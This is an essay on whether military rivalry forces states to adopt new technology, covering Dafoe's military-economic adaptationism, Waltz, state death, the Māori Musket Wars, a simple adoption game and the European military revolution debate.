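# Military competition between states as a force for technological adoption

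## The claim that rivalry forces states to adopt new technology

Military competition is one of the standard explanations for why weapons, and the armies, taxes and industries that go with them, spread from one country to another. The argument is that a state must adopt superior weapons and military organisation because rivals that have them will otherwise defeat it or dictate terms to it. This assumes what political scientists call security competition, in which states fear attack or coercion by one another and have no higher authority to protect them. Historians have applied the argument to Bronze Age chariots and to the gunpowder armies of early modern Europe. It also appears in current debate about artificial intelligence (AI), where some worry that governments will hand military decisions to machines because they expect their rivals to do so.

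The argument addresses a general puzzle about why people have often adopted technologies that left them worse off or that many of them resisted. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who by then directed frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave farming as an example in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He said the health and welfare of the median person probably fell during the long stretch between the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Farming spread anyway, and since technology has no intentions of its own, something else must have driven people to adopt it.

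### Technological determinism and the open door

Technological determinism is a family of claims that give technology a large and partly independent role in shaping society. Merritt Roe Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx, who wrote that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. In an article that Smith's volume reprints, Robert Heilbroner asked by what steps a way of grinding grain could produce a ruling class. The volume's introduction separates hard from soft determinism, a distinction that Conley's course notes, *Technological Determinism (MSTU 4020; Week 2)*, summarise. Hard determinism puts the power to change society in the technology itself, so any society that gets the steam-mill also gets the industrial capitalist. Soft determinism places the technology within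 a social, economic, political and cultural setting, so whether the industrial capitalist follows depends on what else the society has.

Several writers of the 1960s to 1980s came close to the hard version of technological determinism. Jacques Ellul described *la technique*, roughly the most functional way of doing a thing, as a demand that people accept under coercion. Social constructivists later studied how particular machines were developed and found that the people involved had rival ideas of what a bicycle or an aeroplane should be. Since then, scholars have used the term "technological determinism" mostly to criticise other people's views. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026) still calls it a reductionist theory and connects it with talk of an inevitable future shaped by AI.

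Military historians have their own version of this dispute, and its best-known phrase is the medievalist Lynn White Jr.'s image of a technology opening a door that people can choose whether to walk through. His book *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962) examined the origins of feudalism. The Frankish ruler Charles Martel had begun to confiscate church land for a new class of mounted warriors before he fought Muslim raiders at Poitiers in 732, so the battle could not have given him the idea. White suggested that it came from the stirrup, which had just reached Europe from Asia and allowed an armoured rider to lean into his lance with great force. Critics accused White of claiming that the stirrup produced feudalism. The historian Alex Roland defends him in *War and Technology* (2009). White called the stirrup a "catalyst", meaning that its effect depended on conditions already present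 in Frankish society and that it might have had a different effect, or none, elsewhere.

Roland goes further and dismisses technological determinism as a red herring. He thinks White missed that people also open the door, and that those who want to pass through it may hire others to open it. He uses the interwar air forces to show how much choice an invention can leave. The United States and Britain, at a distance from the European continent, developed strategic bombers, while the continental powers concentrated on fighters to control the air over nearby battlefields. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a paper about existential risk from AI, uses his image of the door to argue that the development of military technology is not inevitable.

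Yet one of Roland's own cases is hard to fit to White's image of an open door. When chariots appeared in the Levant in the eighteenth century BCE, he writes, states from Egypt to Mesopotamia "either adopted chariots or ceased to compete in interstate war." Rulers had a choice, but White's image leaves out what happens to those who stay behind when their neighbours go through the door.

### Dafoe's theory of military and economic competition

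In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe agreed with White that technology only opens the door, but added that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through." He had developed this idea in a 2015 article on technological determinism, where he called it military-economic adaptationism. On this account, a group can ignore a new technology until another group uses it to gain an advantage. The rest must then adopt it or lose resources to that group.

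The theory has three conditions. Economic and military competition must be intense and prolonged. Technology must make new configurations possible, where a configuration is a technology together with the organisation, skills and institutions that put it to use. Some of these configurations must give those who have them a competitive advantage. The chariot shows why the theory considers configurations and not just technologies. A chariot corps needed horses, supply and maintenance trains, and crews, and Roland notes that an international aristocracy of charioteers, the Maryannu, grew up to sell its services to the highest bidder.

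Where the conditions hold, Dafoe expects three results. The first is differential proliferation, in which winning configurations spread at the expense of losing ones, even if nobody changes their mind, because the losers' land, people and money pass to the winners. Second, groups adapt by reshaping themselves towards whatever wins. They may do this after a defeat, or beforehand because leaders expect a test (anticipation). Third, over long periods, history should show trends towards the properties that competition rewards. Dafoe's examples include the energy a civilisation can process and the speed of its transport. Trends are the weakest evidence of the three, since people who face no enemy also like to travel faster, and Dafoe says that such patterns are not sufficient evidence.

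The conditions don't mention welfare, so a configuration that wins can spread even if it wins by taxing peasants harder. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites Dafoe's article alongside a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues, who write that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people." They add that even a seemingly beneficial invention can lower well-being if it makes unequal states more competitive. This would resolve the puzzle about farming if farming societies displaced others or scared them into copying.

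Constructivists looked at the historical records and found people deciding freely. Dafoe reconciles this with the claim that rivalry forces adoption by pointing to the scale of study. Scholars who study single decisions tend to find choice, while scholars who study centuries tend to find patterns, and both can be right. War is rare in the life of a workshop or a town council, but hardly any society escapes it over several centuries. Dafoe compares the constructivists to scientists who know that wind and thrown stones make waves, and so laugh at a colleague who has noticed that the water is highest when the moon is overhead. The colleague has found a real pattern but lacks a mechanism to explain it. Dafoe proposes military and economic competition as the mechanism behind the patterns of long-run history. It sets an outer limit on the choices that people make locally for their own reasons.

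He illustrates the limit with British electricity. Britain long kept small local power stations, which suited its tradition of local government, until the cost became excessive under the strain of war and the country moved to a national grid. (The 2015 article places the turning point in the First World War and the interview in the Second; the First fits better, since Parliament legislated for the grid in 1926.) The case comes from the historian Thomas Hughes, who drew nearly the opposite lesson. American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve* reports his account of nervous small-town councils blocking electrification for years in Victorian England, and his conclusion that technology is "quite tamable". Both readings fit the facts, since the councils did delay electrification and the local system did eventually give way. But the case does not show that Britain would have lost a war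 without a grid, so it is better evidence that keeping the local system was costly than that Britain needed a grid to survive.

### Speed, necessity and invention

Much writing on the subject conflates three claims that need different evidence: that rivalry speeds up adoption, that it makes adoption unavoidable, and that it drives innovation. Adoption means bringing a technology or a form of organisation into regular use, wherever it was invented. Innovation means creating or improving one. Godin (2013), in *Invention Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation*, describes a tradition that treats innovation as the entire sequence from invention to diffusion, with adoption as its last stage. E-International Relations' *Technology and Military Diffusion* draws a distinction closer to the one used here, between innovation and emulation, the copying of other armies. A state can adopt a technology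 without any innovation of its own. The Byzantines, for example, got Greek fire, their navy's incendiary weapon, from a Syrian engineer named Kallinikos.

The claim about speed is the most modest. It is only that a threatened state adopts a useful weapon sooner than it would if it were secure. The claim would be weaker if threatened and secure states with similar wealth and access to the weapon adopted it at about the same time. A single state's slow adoption is little evidence for or against it.

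The claim that rivalry makes adoption unavoidable is much stronger, and it is the one that the word "forced" describes. Rivalry forces a state to adopt a technology when the likely alternative is defeat or domination by rivals who have it. Domination includes outcomes short of conquest, such as a treaty signed under threat from a foreign fleet. Roland is right that people can always resist, and leaders can still refuse, but the claim concerns the consequences of refusing. A government that buys fighter jets because its neighbour's parade looked impressive, or because a manufacturer lobbied for the order, acts under no such threat, even if its ministers talk of security.

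A state would be evidence against this claim if it faced severe and lasting rivalry, had access to a weapon that gave its rivals a real advantage, declined to adopt it, and still kept its independence. A state that merely adopted the weapon late would not count. A state protected by an ocean would not count either, because it would not meet the first of Dafoe's conditions.

A combatant can counter a rival's weapon without adopting the same one. Roland contrasts the two wars in Iraq. In 1991 Saddam Hussein met a mechanised American army with a mechanised army of his own and lost to the better-equipped side. The insurgents of the later war used assassination, sabotage and terror, with simple tools, and kept their edge until the United States adjusted its own technology. The comparison is limited because the insurgents were not a state. Still, the Iraqi army had mechanised and lost, so adoption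 does not guarantee safety. Anyone who calls adoption unavoidable should specify whether they mean adopting the rival's particular weapon or only some effective reply to it.

The Second World War is the favourite example of war driving innovation. Roland calls it the first war in which the weapons in use at the end differed significantly from those at the start, and he lists jet aircraft, guided missiles, microwave radar, the proximity fuse and the atomic bomb. But his account also gives the best reason to doubt that war by itself drives invention. Before the second half of the twentieth century, he writes, commanders expected to retire with the same instruments they had first learned to use. Wars were common in those earlier centuries, so if war were enough to drive invention, weapons should have changed faster. Roland instead credits institutions, above all the permanent research and development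 that the American military set up after 1945. He describes the result as an arms race "not necessarily with any particular enemy, but with the status quo." Rivalry may have been the reason for setting up the laboratories, but they can go on producing weapons without a close rival. Long, hard wars fought with static weapons therefore count against the claim that rivalry drives innovation, and so would steady improvement in places that faced little threat. Neither would show whether rivalry speeds the adoption of weapons that already exist.

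### Where the theory applies, and how it can mislead

Dafoe restricts the theory to settings where competition is severe. In 2015 he judged that military competition had become much milder than in earlier centuries, and in 2025 he repeated that it "has declined a lot". Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, raised the case of Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours and does not set its housing policy out of fear that France will invade. Dafoe replied that the pressure is still there, and that the claim that a country is losing ground to an adversary can still strongly motivate domestic reform. That is surely true, but it is a weaker claim than his original one. It shows that politicians respond to talk of a threat, but not that their country would be defeated or dominated if they ignored it, and a secure nuclear power often would not be.

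A second caveat is that the theory is flexible enough to explain any weapon that spread by saying afterwards that it must have conferred an advantage. Some 5,000 chariots fought at Kadesh in 1275 BCE, but within a century the chariot had lost its dominance in Levantine warfare, which Roland offers as evidence against determinism. An adaptationist could reply that the advantage had gone, and could attribute its loss to iron weapons for the infantry, new infantry tactics, or bankruptcy brought on by the arms race itself, all of which Roland lists as possible causes. If the theory can count both the chariot's rise and its fall as confirmation, neither is a real test. A test would need evidence about the advantage that does not come from the outcome, such as battle results or the costs that rulers faced at the time. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, warns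 that military historians are prone to this kind of error because they have mostly avoided determinism as an explicit category, and so can fall into it without noticing, particularly when they write about military revolutions.

Dafoe tests the theory by looking for a mechanism as well as a pattern, and for cases that could contradict it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he says he looked for a society that had chosen to go against what military and economic competition rewarded, to see how long the choice could last. He settled on Japan, which turned away from firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns and reversed course after American warships arrived in 1853. He also concedes that few cases are so clear. Communities copy those they admire, who tend to be rich and powerful, so admiration and fear often lead to the adoption of the same technology.

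## How pressure reaches a state through conquest, imitation and anticipation

Dafoe's theory leaves open how a foreign threat leads a state to order muskets. A practice can spread by three routes: elimination, when states that have it conquer or absorb states that lack it; emulation, when states copy a successful rival; and anticipation, when states adopt it before any defeat. The routes differ in what people must know for them to work, how fast they are, and how easily they spread the wrong practice.

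Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) gives the standard account of competitive pressure on states. It is the founding text of neorealism, a school that explains what states do mainly by the absence of any authority above them. Waltz compared states to firms in a market, where firms that use a cheaper method prosper and the rest go bankrupt, whether or not their owners understand why the method is cheaper. He thought that the system of states shapes its members similarly, through competition and socialisation. His example of competition is the Prussian general staff, which the other continental powers and Japan copied after Prussia's victories over Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71. Socialisation draws states towards common ways of behaving even outside war. The Bolsheviks, for example, took power in 1917 expecting to do without diplomacy, but within a few years they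 were practising it much as other states did.

Mearsheimer (2009) points out in *Reckless States and Realism* that Waltz chose to build his theory without assuming that states act rationally. The theory therefore relies heavily on his comparison of states with firms. If some states are foolish, something other than their own good sense has to bring them into line. Bankruptcy does this in a market, but among states it would have to be conquest, or the sight of what happened to another state.

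### What each route requires

Conquest can spread a military practice even if neither the winners nor the losers know why the winners won. Suppose that two kingdoms out of ten drill their infantry, and that over a century those two absorb four of the others. The share of kingdoms with drilled infantry has risen from a fifth to a third, though no ruler has changed his mind about drill. The process is slow because it depends on wars that end in annexation, and crude because states fall for many reasons. In 1866 the Hanoverian army beat a Prussian force at Langensalza, then surrendered to larger numbers. Prussia annexed Hanover, and whatever the Hanoverian army did well disappeared with the kingdom.

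To emulate another state, a government must see it succeed and judge why it did. The success can happen on another continent, so a state can learn from it without being defeated itself, but the cause is hard to judge. Prussia's victory in 1870–71 might have come from its general staff, conscripts, railways or steel artillery, or from the mistakes of French generals. A government that cannot tell which of these mattered may copy all the Prussian features. Emulation takes years or decades, because another state's war must first produce a result and the copier must then hire instructors and train a generation of officers.

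The best-studied cases outside Europe are in South America. Resende-Santos (2007) extends Waltz's theory to explain why countries copy one another's armies, and examines how Argentina, Brazil and Chile built modern mass armies on European lines. Chile began in 1885 by hiring a Prussian officer, Emil Körner, two years after it beat Peru and Bolivia in the War of the Pacific. Argentina, then disputing the Andean border with Chile, opened a war academy with German instructors in 1900 and introduced conscription the next year. Brazil passed a conscription law in 1908 but did not start calling men up until 1916, and in 1919 it contracted a French military mission.

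Chile, Argentina and Brazil had not lost wars to the armies they copied, and Chile had just won a war. They were imitating Europe's victors and also anticipating trouble with their neighbours. The order in which they reformed their armies fits a pattern of each state reacting to a neighbour's new army, although the sequence took more than thirty years. Brazil chose France as its model months after France had been on the winning side of the First World War, which suggests that governments often copied the most recent victor. Admiration for Europe's leading armies would also explain much of this, but it explains less well why Argentina introduced conscription during a border dispute.

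Anticipation can be the fastest route because leaders do not have to wait for a war, their own or another state's. They need only a forecast of who might attack them and what a new weapon would do in that attack. But they can also fool themselves most easily this way, because they have no result to check the forecast against.

### How often losers disappeared

How much each route matters depends partly on how often states have died. In *State Death*, Tanisha Fazal found that about half the countries on a world map in 1816 no longer exist, but that disappearances have been rare since 1945. State death here means the formal loss of control over foreign policy, the definition used in *When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen 2012). A state can die in this sense while its people, language and local officials remain.

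Half of the states were eliminated, but over a long period. If nearly all of the losses fell between 1816 and 1945, a typical state's risk was about half of one per cent a year, or roughly five per cent a decade. Conquest at that rate was much too slow to explain how European armies replaced muzzle-loading muskets with breech-loading rifles within a few decades of the nineteenth century. Waltz himself remarked that few states die while many firms do, which weakens his comparison of the two on its most important point.

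Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, argues that the states most vulnerable to elimination were buffer states, which lie between two rivals. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer, so each has a reason to take it first. Poland is a familiar example from before the period Fazal studies. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided it among themselves, taking the last of it in 1795. Poland's army was weak, but its position would have endangered even a state with a stronger one. Some states that existed in 1816 later became part of the new Germany and Italy. Insofar as location and national unification decided which states disappeared, survival did not depend on having good weapons.

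Rulers of large states were safer still. The economic historian Philip Hoffman, in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), found that defeat in a foreign war never toppled a major European monarch between 1500 and 1790, even though these centuries were among the most warlike in European history.

Hoffman's finding covers only major powers, and small ones fared much worse. By the sociologist Charles Tilly's count, Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Many of them passed to a neighbour by marriage, inheritance or treaty, but others fell to armies they could not match. A small principality faced a real prospect of elimination over a century or two, while a defeated France or Austria usually lost a province, took on debt and suffered some humiliation.

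Most defeated states survived, so they could learn. Napoleon crushed Prussia in 1806 and took about half its territory, but he let it survive, and the reforms that followed helped create the army that other states copied after 1870. Emulation and anticipation must therefore account for most of the spread of military technology among large states, and for nearly all of it since 1945. Both depend on what leaders believe. A government copies a weapon only if it thinks the weapon wins wars and that a war may come, whereas conquest removes a state whether or not its rulers understood the danger. Fazal attributes the decline of violent state death to a norm against conquest, and warns that violent state death could become common again if that norm erodes.

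### A fast case: the Musket Wars

The same pressures acted on polities that were not states in early nineteenth-century New Zealand. Perhaps 100,000 Māori lived there in tribes, or iwi, with no authority above them. Around 1807 the northern iwi Ngāpuhi took a few muskets on an expedition against its neighbour Ngāti Whātua, but Ngāti Whātua attacked first, at Moremonui. According to RNZ's *The Musket Wars*, the Ngāti Whātua leader Murupaenga ordered his warriors to drop to the ground when Ngāpuhi raised their guns. The shots passed overhead, and his men closed in with clubs before Ngāpuhi could reload.

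One of the survivors, Hongi Hika, hid in a swamp and watched his relatives die. Although a handful of muskets had failed in the battle, Hongi and his wife Turikātuku, his closest adviser, decided that Ngāpuhi would be unbeatable if they had enough of them. This was almost purely anticipation, since imitating the winners would have meant relying on clubs. Hongi encouraged missionaries to settle nearby because he expected trade to follow. In 1820 he travelled to England, where he met George IV, and on the way home he exchanged most of the gifts he had received there for 300 muskets in Sydney, according to *Hongi Hika* on NZHistory, the New Zealand government's history site.

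The forecast seemed to come true almost at once. In 1822 about 3,000 Ngāpuhi attacked Mātakitaki, a set of fortresses where some 5,000 people of the Waikato tribes were sheltering. The defenders panicked at the gunfire, a bridge collapsed under those who fled, and up to 1,500 people died. Other iwi now had a strong reason to buy muskets. Keane, in *Musket wars*, reports that in 1820 a single gun cost 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs, though the price later fell. Tribes turned their economies to producing goods for the traders. War captives grew much of the food, so a successful raid supplied labour to pay for the muskets used in the next one.

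By the 1830s, only a decade or so after Hongi's return from Sydney, most tribes were heavily armed. Guns spread quickly because survivors of raids had seen what they could do, and because European traders sold them ready-made, so tribes didn't need to manufacture their own. Learning to use them well took longer. Keane describes warriors who at first shot badly and had too little powder to practise with, and who only later developed tactics suited to the weapon, such as controlled volleys.

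Elimination in the strict sense played a smaller part than the death toll of about 20,000 might suggest. Hongi almost never occupied defeated people's land, because he fought for *mana*, or prestige, and *utu*, the settling of old scores. Groups that fell behind in acquiring muskets often fled, and the area around modern Auckland stood mostly empty between 1825 and 1835. Te Rauparaha of Ngāti Toa did seize territory as he moved south, after Waikato rivals with muskets had driven him from his home. He conquered much of the South Island until the Ngāi Tahu obtained muskets too, and by 1833 they were sending war parties north against him. The nearest thing to elimination came in 1835, when two iwi got hold of a ship, invaded the Chatham Islands, and killed or enslaved the pacifist Moriori, who had until then been protected by the islands' distance from the mainland.

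People whose neighbours had muskets could buy their own or try to avoid fighting. Steve Watters, writing for NZHistory, lists diplomacy, arranged marriages, gifts and escape among the ways people avoided it. After Mātakitaki, a marriage between leading families sealed a peace between Ngāpuhi and Waikato. Groups that had muskets did not always use them. In 1819 two branches of Ngāpuhi had guns but fought each other with traditional weapons because they were close kin and wanted to keep the deaths down.

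Historians disagree about how much the musket itself contributed. Paul D'Arcy, quoted by RNZ, points to fights across the Pacific in which warriors waited for a volley and then rushed the musketeers as they reloaded. Angela Ballara argues that the wars grew out of Māori custom and would have happened anyway, and that the musket only made them more destructive. She and James Belich both give much of the credit to the potato, which let war parties travel further and fight for longer. Muskets and potatoes spread in the same years, so historians cannot cleanly separate their effects. If the sceptics are right, the iwi that ruined themselves to buy guns overestimated what guns could do, but they were responding to the advantage they believed their enemies had.

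Belich writes that the wars "stopped when and because everyone had them", meaning both muskets and potatoes. Defenders had also rebuilt their fortresses with trenches and firing positions, so attackers could no longer count on an easy victory. NZHistory's *End of the wars* adds that by then tribal economies could not sustain fighting on this scale. The iwi had sacrificed a great deal to get muskets that no longer gave any of them an easy advantage. But the wars had also redrawn tribal boundaries, which Keane counts among their most significant results.

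### A condition for adoption

A game between two states, with invented numbers, illustrates how adopting a technology can be the sensible choice for each state and still leave both worse off.

In a simple model, two equal states each decide whether to adopt a new weapon. War breaks out with probability *q*. If both states or neither have the weapon, each wins with probability 1/2. If only one has it, that state wins with probability 1/2 + *a*, and its rival with probability 1/2 − *a*. Winning is worth *V* more than losing. Adoption costs *k* whether or not war breaks out.

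If the rival has not adopted, a state can expect *q*·*V*/2 from holding back and *q*·(1/2 + *a*)·*V* − *k* from adopting, so it gains *q*·*a*·*V* − *k* by adopting. If the rival has adopted, the state can expect *q*·(1/2 − *a*)·*V* from holding back and *q*·*V*/2 − *k* from adopting, so it gains the same amount. A state therefore does better to adopt whenever *q*·*a*·*V* is greater than *k*, regardless of what its rival does.

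Let *V* be 100, *a* 0.2, *q* 0.5 and *k* 5. Then *q*·*a*·*V* is 10, which exceeds 5, and both states adopt. Each can expect the following:

| | Rival does not adopt | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| State does not adopt | 25 | 15 |
| State adopts | 30 | 20 |

Both states would prefer 25 each to the 20 each they end up with. The difference is *k*, the cost of a weapon that gives neither an advantage when both have it. But a state that held back alone would get 15, and neither can trust the other to hold back too. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

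So far the state has been treated as a single decision-maker, but the people who decide may lose something that the country as a whole does not. A cavalry aristocracy, for example, might expect to lose its rank if infantry with guns wins the battles. If this loss to domestic power-holders, *h*, is 8, they weigh the benefit of adopting, which is still 10, against 13 and refuse. They refuse even if the rival has adopted and their own chance of winning has dropped from 50 to 30 per cent, because by their reckoning holding back leaves them with 15 and catching up with only 12. If the threat grows and *q* rises to 0.7, the benefit rises to 14 and they adopt.

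One more term covers whatever leaders gain from owning the weapon apart from its use in war, chiefly prestige. Call it *r*. The full adoption condition is then that a state adopts when

*q*·*a*·*V* + *r* > *k* + *h*.

If *q* is 0.5 again, an *r* of 4 is enough to make the cavalry aristocracy adopt, by 14 to 13. Since *r* doesn't depend on the chance of war, even a state with no enemies will buy a weapon if the prestige is worth more than the costs. A purchase alone therefore doesn't show whether rivalry caused it.

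The condition simplifies by holding the chance of war fixed, although Ngāpuhi's muskets made raiding more attractive and a weapon that deters attack would make war less likely. It also includes only one response to a rival's weapon, whereas Māori defenders redesigned their fortresses as well. *V* depends on the consequences of losing. A small principality that expected annexation had far more at stake than one of Hoffman's monarchs, who could lose a war and keep his throne.

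The most important qualification is that leaders do not know *a*, the amount by which a new weapon will improve their chances, so they act on an estimate. With the numbers above, and leaving out *h* and *r*, a state adopts if it estimates *a* at more than 0.1. Leaders who estimate 0.2 when the true value is 0.02 spend 5 on a benefit worth 1, while those who estimate 0.05 when it is 0.2 save 5 but forgo a benefit worth 10. Either mistake may go unnoticed until there is a war, and even then one battle may not reveal the true value. After Moremonui, Ngāti Whātua could reasonably have estimated *a* at close to zero. Hongi Hika, who had watched the same battle, estimated it to be very high, and in 1825 he came back with his muskets and defeated them.

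## The military revolution debate and what gunpowder changed in Europe

Muskets remade warfare between Māori tribes in about twenty years. In Europe, gunpowder's effects took several centuries, and historians have argued since 1955 about how large they were. The military revolution is the thesis that new ways of fighting transformed Europe's armies in the early modern period, and that the cost of those armies transformed its states. It is the most detailed historical case for forced adoption, because its defenders try to trace every step from a weapon to a new kind of government.

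### Volley fire and drill

Michael Roberts, a historian of Sweden, proposed the thesis in a Belfast lecture that he published as *The Military Revolution, 1560-1660* (1956). His argument started with infantry tactics. In the early sixteenth century, armies fought in large squares of pikemen. Dutch commanders in the 1590s, and the Swedish king Gustavus Adolphus a generation later, spread their men into shallower lines so that more of them could fire.

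The musket's great weakness was the time it took to reload. An expert could fire about once every two minutes, according to the University of Oregon's *Was there a Military Revolution in Sixteenth- and Seventeenth-Century Europe?* A line that fires all at once is nearly defenceless until it has reloaded, which is how Ngāti Whātua beat the first Ngāpuhi muskets at Moremonui. In December 1594, Willem Lodewijk of Nassau described a remedy in a letter to his cousin Maurice, who commanded the Dutch army. Geoffrey Parker, the thesis's best-known defender, translates the letter in *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?* (2022).

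The first rank fires together, then marches to the rear and reloads. The second rank fires and follows, then the third, and by the time the last rank has fired, the first is ready again. With ten ranks and a two-minute reload, the unit can fire a volley every twelve seconds. It fires no more bullets than before, but the enemy no longer has a two-minute gap between volleys in which to charge.

The men behind had to stand still while those in front walked away from the enemy, so the method was useless without drill. In August 1595 about 2,500 Dutch infantry practised forming and re-forming while the two cousins watched, and the army drilled daily from then on. By 1607 the Dutch had an illustrated manual that divided the handling of a musket into 42 numbered positions.

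Roberts based the rest of his argument on this training. Rulers who had paid for drill could no longer afford to dismiss their soldiers at the end of each campaign, so they kept standing armies. Steady troops let a commander run several armies at once. This required more men, who in turn required more money, food and officials. Jeremy Black, in *Was there a Military Revolution in Early Modern Europe?*, sums up Roberts's conclusion that the modern art of war "made possible – and necessary – the creation of the modern state."

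Parker was the first to test this chain in detail, in *The "Military Revolution," 1560-1660* (1976). The Spanish army, which Roberts had treated as backward, already fought in companies of 120 to 150 men in the 1560s, and its old-style infantry routed the Swedes at Nördlingen in 1634. Armies had also begun to grow too early for Roberts's explanation. Emperor Charles V had 55,000 men at the siege of Metz in 1552, before Maurice was born, and Spain had 86,000 in the Netherlands in 1574, when Maurice was six.

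David Parrott, who studied the French army of the period, doubted that the new tactics won battles. In *Strategy and Tactics in the Thirty Years' War* (1985) he observes that the German Protestants who adopted small Dutch-style units suffered one major defeat after another until 1631. Infantry with pikes, muskets and reserves could hold off almost any frontal attack, and a volley that killed the front rank left a barrier of bodies in the attackers' path. Victory usually went to the side whose cavalry beat the opposing cavalry and then struck the infantry from the flank or rear.

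If Parrott is right, Dutch drill added little to an army's chance of winning, so rivals had no good reason to copy it and the chain fails at its first step. Yet rivals did copy it. Gustavus won at Breitenfeld in September 1631 with volley fire, and fourteen months later, at Lützen, his Catholic enemies fired volleys too. Parker now considers Lützen the first battle that musket volleys decided, although in 1976 he thought the technique had limited practical value until armies had a better musket. Archaeologists have since examined 47 skeletons from a mass grave there and found that bullets killed more of the men than blades did. This is good evidence that firearms were deadly on one part of a field where some 6,000 men died, but poor evidence that firing by ranks made them deadlier. Because both armies fired by ranks, we also cannot tell from the battle how much an army gained by adopting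 the technique.

### Siege cannon and the bastion

In *The Military Revolution* (1988), Parker argued that the revolution began with siege warfare, rather than on the battlefield as earlier accounts had held. By the 1430s, gunpowder artillery could knock down the high, thin walls of medieval towns. Ferdinand and Isabella of Spain took almost 180 siege guns against Granada in the 1480s, and the kingdom, which had held out for centuries, fell within a few years. Between about 1450 and the 1520s, Italian architects developed defenses against such artillery.

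Engineers built walls low to offer a small target and thick to absorb shot. Along the walls they set four-sided platforms called bastions, which jut out to a point. Guns in a bastion's sides fire along the face of the wall and of the next bastion, so attackers cannot shelter at the foot of either. A round medieval tower, by contrast, leaves a patch of ground in front of it that defenders on the neighbouring towers cannot hit.

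Besiegers could seldom storm such a town, so they had to surround it and starve it while the defenders' guns kept them at a distance. This might take more men because the siege line gets longer as it moves outward. A ring of trenches 500 metres from the centre of a town is about 3 kilometres long, but one at 1,500 metres is over 9 kilometres long and takes three times as many soldiers to hold at the same density.

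Parker argues that the need to starve out bastioned towns caused the first big increase in army size, in the 1530s. To pay for their armies, rulers raised taxes and borrowed. His 1976 estimates of the troops in the pay of four powers run as follows:

| | 1470s | 1550s | 1590s | 1630s | 1650s | 1700s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 20,000 | 150,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
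| France | 40,000 | 50,000 | 80,000 | 150,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Dutch Republic | – | – | 20,000 | 50,000 | – | 100,000 |
| Sweden | – | – | 15,000 | 45,000 | 70,000 | 100,000 |

(The last Spanish figure covers metropolitan Spain only.)

Critics have disputed several steps of this argument. Cannon took fewer castles than the usual account implies. Agoston (2013), in *War-Winning Weapons?*, points out that few states could make guns big enough to break down walls, that these guns were hard to move, and that castles often surrendered because they had run out of food, men or hope of relief.

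The link between fortresses and army size is weaker still. Parrott found that the armies that met in battle in the 1640s and 1650s were no larger than those of the previous century. About 72,000 men fought at Breitenfeld, and no battle matched it until the 1660s. Parker can reply that siege warfare scatters soldiers, since Gustavus had about 20,000 men at Lützen and another 100,000 campaigning elsewhere. But if bastions required more besiegers, siege armies should have grown. The historian John Lynn compared French siege armies between 1445 and 1715 and found no growth. He gave more weight to Europe's rising population and wealth in explaining why armies grew overall.

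Parrott's own explanation for larger armies is partly political, since rulers had begun to use armies to intimidate whole populations. He also argues that no clever tactic could make up for being heavily outnumbered, so once the Habsburgs had built a huge army, Sweden and France had to try to match it. Rivalry still directly forced states to change, but by enlarging their armies rather than by adopting a new technology. The fortress dispute therefore weakens the claim that new weapons made armies larger, but not the claim that states enlarged their armies in response to their rivals.

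### One revolution or several

Clifford Rogers thought that Roberts and Parker had both dated the start of the military revolution too late. In *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War* (1993) he proposed a series of revolutions, each an attempt to reverse an imbalance created by the last. Foot soldiers defeated mounted knights in the fourteenth century, artillery overcame walls in the fifteenth, and bastions withstood artillery in the sixteenth. Better use of firearms followed between about 1580 and 1630, and a great expansion of armies after 1650. Rogers called this pattern of long stability and short bursts of change punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology. The pattern fits the forced-adoption argument well, because each burst begins when one side gains an advantage and continues as the others try to cancel it.

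Black dates the major changes to either the Middle Ages or the period after 1660, and considers Roberts's century comparatively quiet. He argues that the growth of the state made larger armies possible. Parker's table gives him some support, since it shows the French army quadrupling after the 1650s, well over a century after the bastion reached its mature form.

Parker answers with a thought experiment borrowed from the historians MacGregor Knox and Williamson Murray. A commander from the battle of St Quentin in 1557, transported to Lützen, would have struggled to understand what he saw, whereas the commanders at Lützen could have grasped the basic ideas behind the fighting of 1914. This is a contestable judgement about tactics, and it has no bearing on Black's argument about when states became able to pay for large armies.

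The dispute over timing weakens the claim that rivalry drove innovation more than the claim that it drove adoption. European rulers had dangerous neighbours throughout, and they could copy quickly once an advantage existed or seemed to. Even so, Black warns in *European Warfare 1494-1660 and the Military Revolution* against assuming that everyone else was copying Spain or Sweden. Recent work on the British Isles and Eastern Europe has found that armies there developed in their own ways.

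### Whether the army or the state came first

Charles Tilly argued in 1975 that war drove the formation of states: "War made the state, and the state made war." Rulers who wanted to fight needed men, weapons and food, and had to extract them from subjects who resisted or bargained. They built treasuries, tax offices and courts to do this, and these institutions outlasted the wars. A ruler who could then raise more revenue could fight again, and neighbours who raised less were in danger. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), Tilly added that the way states formed depended on the resources available to their rulers. Russian rulers took men and grain from a poor countryside by force, while the Dutch could borrow from merchants.

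Parker noted in 1976 that the main waves of administrative reform in western Europe, in the 1530s, the 1580s and the late seventeenth century, coincided with the main increases in army size. This timing does not show whether growing armies led states to build the offices that paid for them, or whether armies grew only where governments could already pay. But Parker also found evidence that supports the second explanation. Between the 1530s and the 1580s armies stopped growing, although bastioned towns were multiplying, because no government had the organisation to mobilise, pay and supply more men.

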